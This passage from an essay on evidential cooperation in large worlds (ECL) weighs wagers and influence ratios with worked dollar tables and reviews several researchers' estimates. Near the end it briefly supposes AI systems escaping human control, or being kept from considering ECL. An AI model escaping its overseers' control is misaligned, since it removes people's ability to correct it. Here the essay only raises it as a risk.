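The wager also applies only to altruists, since someone who cares only about nearby patients gains nothing from lives saved elsewhere. ECL has the same requirement, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out.

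Accepting the wager doesn't commit you to ECL. In the medicine example, everyone you influence saves lives, which you want whether they are near copies or strangers. In ECL, your influence on agents who share your values counts against cooperating, because if you cooperate, they also give up some of their work promoting those values. You could therefore follow EDT because of the wager and still conclude that the influence ratio is too high to justify cooperating.

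### A wager on the broad view

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines three wagers for the view that ECL should affect what people do. Jim Buhler thinks there may be a wager for assuming that you influence a substantial number of agents with other values, though he reports that Gloor raised seemingly compelling objections to Treutlein's wagers.

The argument for cooperating when unsure is that you lose little if your influence doesn't reach agents with different values, and could gain a lot if it does. Chi and Aldred's million-agent model provides an illustrative test of this argument. If the broad view is right and the model's figures hold, cooperating gains your values about $9. If the broad view is wrong, your loss depends on which narrower view is right.

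Suppose you still have an influence of 0.002 on the 10,000 agents who share your values, but none on anyone else. Cooperating then loses about $20, because you draw about 20 of these agents away from their own work and get nothing back from the others. The wager is worth taking only if you give the broad view at least a 69% chance. If you instead have no influence on anyone, you lose only the $0.97 you gave up yourself, and a 9% chance of the broad view being right is enough.

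The table adds a case with stronger influence on agents who share your values, and a population 1,000 times as large with the same proportions.

| If the broad view is wrong, you have | Loss from cooperating (1 million agents) | Chance of the broad view needed (1 million agents) | Chance needed (1 billion agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on anyone | $0.97 | 9% | 0.009% |
| Influence of 0.002 on agents with your values only | $20 | 69% | 65% |
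| Influence of 0.02 on agents with your values only | $195 | 95% | 95% |

A larger universe makes the wager much stronger against the view that you influence nobody, because the possible gain grows while the loss stays at $0.97. But against the view that you influence only agents with your values, the gain and the loss grow together. People who hold the fragile view usually accept that they influence near copies, who share their values, so the wager gives them little reason to cooperate. It works best on people who doubt acausal influence altogether, and in a very large universe they would have to act on tiny probabilities, much as the mugger asks people to do.

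If you are unsure between all three positions, you can't rely on the 9% figure either. Suppose you give a 40% chance to the broad view, 30% to an influence of 0.002 on only those agents who share your values, and 30% to no influence at all. Cooperating in the million-agent model then loses about $2.70 on average.

In this wager, your influence on exact copies affects what you should do, because every copy that cooperates with you adds to what you could lose. Chi and Aldred, by contrast, say in their FAQ that influence on exact copies doesn't affect what you should do.

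You don't have to decide once and for all between cooperating and defecting, because you can accept only the better opportunities. If your influence on agents with your values is certain and only your influence on the rest is in doubt, you can multiply the doubtful influence by the chance that it exists. A 50% chance turns an influence ratio of 2 into an effective ratio of 4. In a very large population where 1% of agents share your values, each $1 you give up then has to produce at least this much:

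| Chance that the broad view is right | Effective influence ratio | Value each $1 must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | $1.98 |
| 50% | 4 | $3.88 |
| 25% | 8 | $7.48 |
| 10% | 20 | $16.81 |

So even someone who considers the broad view unlikely can have a reason to help others when it costs very little.

An infinite universe complicates all these calculations. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, the total under ordinary arithmetic is infinite, just as it would be if each gained $2, so cooperating and defecting look equally good. Chi and Aldred reply that infinity causes trouble for most ethical theories, and that some leading proposals for dealing with it would still rank the $2 outcome higher.

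### The case for keeping to your own values

Buhler advises carrying on as if you had never heard of ECL, because you can't tell what the agents you influence want. He makes an exception if someone provides solid evidence for doing otherwise, but he doubts that such evidence will ever appear.

This objection still applies to the wager, which depends on cooperation being beneficial if influence is broad. If half of what each cooperator gives goes to the wrong values, as in the earlier example, cooperating in the million-agent model loses about $6 even if you are certain of the broad view, so no level of confidence in that view would make cooperating worthwhile.

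Buhler also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that acting on such ideas with our present understanding will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory is correct. Carlsmith compares the situation to climbing a ladder where each rung is a new consideration that reverses the previous conclusion. If you expect several more reversals, your present estimate of the influence ratio isn't a good enough reason to make large sacrifices.

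This is a better reason for caution than for ignoring ECL completely. Someone who keeps to their own values is also guessing that the influence ratio is too high or that they can't find out how to help. If that guess is wrong, they and the agents they influence miss out on gains from trade. The case for keeping to your own values is strongest when helping others means giving up a lot and you know little about what they want.

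A more general worry is that your choices may have good and bad acausal effects that you can't foresee. Chi and Aldred answer that this is true whether or not you take part in ECL, since ignoring such effects doesn't remove them. They also consider the opposite wager, that if you have no idea what to do in a large world, you might as well act as if the world were small, where you do know what to do. They are uncomfortable with this because always assuming that you live in a world you understand would commit you to many other dubious bets.

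### Estimating influence case by case

Finnveden estimates influence separately for different groups and kinds of decision. This avoids a general choice between the fragile and broad views, though the estimates still rest on intuition.

Finnveden compares people who mainly want to bring about a very good future with people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of both groups can follow the same argument for helping the other group, which suggests that one person's decision is about equally good evidence about both groups. But your decision may tell you most about people who are especially similar to you, and they may tend to share your values. Finnveden guesses that our decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share ours, so we should care at least 10% as much about those people's values as about our own.

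This corresponds to an influence ratio of at most 10. Oesterheld gives an example calculation that assumes all the agents' decisions correlate perfectly, which makes the influence ratio 1. In that case your own values get no priority, so you should help someone else whenever you can do more for them than for yourself.

Finnveden would be surprised if ECL recommended giving a random alien's values more than half the weight of our own. Finnveden is also unsure whether we should expect to have any useful influence on distant AI systems whose values differ from what their creators intended, because their minds and situations probably differ more from ours than those of evolved aliens do.

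There may be exceptions. If you favour EDT and believe that many AIs will use it but almost nobody does before advanced AI arrives, you could have more influence on the average AI than on the average pre-AI agent, as Finnveden notes. But the AIs would have the same reason to doubt their influence on pre-AI agents. Since a deal has to benefit both sides, your greater influence on AIs wouldn't guarantee that one exists.

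When many agents share a value, their number can also make up for weaker influence on each of them. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your vision of a good future, but your influence on each is half as strong. In Finnveden's illustration, work to reduce suffering then becomes five times as valuable as it was before.

### What supporters recommend

Chi thinks the influence ratio is low enough for cooperation, but in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, she and Aldred suggest leaving the question of what particular aliens want to the future. For now, they suggest choosing actions that probably benefit many kinds of agents without giving up much of our own values, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality and making advanced AI systems cooperative, whether or not those systems share human values.

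The recommendation about AI rests on the possibility that advanced AI systems will know far more than we do about what distant civilisations want, and will control far more resources. Chi and Aldred think some of this work may be urgent, because people could lose the chance to influence AI systems if those systems escape human control, or if whoever controls them doesn't want them to consider ECL. An AI might also share our values but reason badly about acausal influence. Since learning more can reduce influence, some commitments may be worth more if we make them early.

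The work risks taking effort away from making AI systems safe. A half-hearted attempt may not help much, since under EDT it would be evidence that similar civilisations are also making only half-hearted attempts.

One commenter on the FAQ doubts that humans will understand decision theory well enough in time to choose one for an AI. The commenter would rather make AI systems good at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make highly consequential choices. Chi largely agrees and says she isn't excited about the existing ideas for what to do. She suggests using tests of decision-theoretic reasoning to study how training affects AI systems' views, and warning the systems early about actions that might reduce their influence on other agents.

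Estimates of how much ECL matters vary widely and measure different things. Oesterheld told Chi and Aldred that acting on ECL is roughly as valuable to him as multiplying both his own resources and those of the agents he strongly influences who share his values by 1.5 to 5. With a ratio of 2, the million-agent model gives a result close to the bottom of this range. At the same ratio, it would reach the top only if each $1 given up produced about $10 instead of $3.

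The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that working out what ECL recommends, how seriously to take it and whether anyone can act on it would be 5–10% as valuable as answering the corresponding questions about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals we intend). He based this on guesses that building an AI suited to ECL might be 20% as good as building an aligned one and 20% as tractable. He later said both 20% figures seemed too low.

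Finnveden tentatively estimates that cooperation with evolved aliens makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to improve how AI systems treat distant civilisations, but doesn't estimate how important that work was to begin with. Finnveden expects much smaller effects on other priorities. For instance, if humanity died out, aliens might settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to count that as a partial benefit. But Finnveden doubts that this would reduce the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI by more than half.
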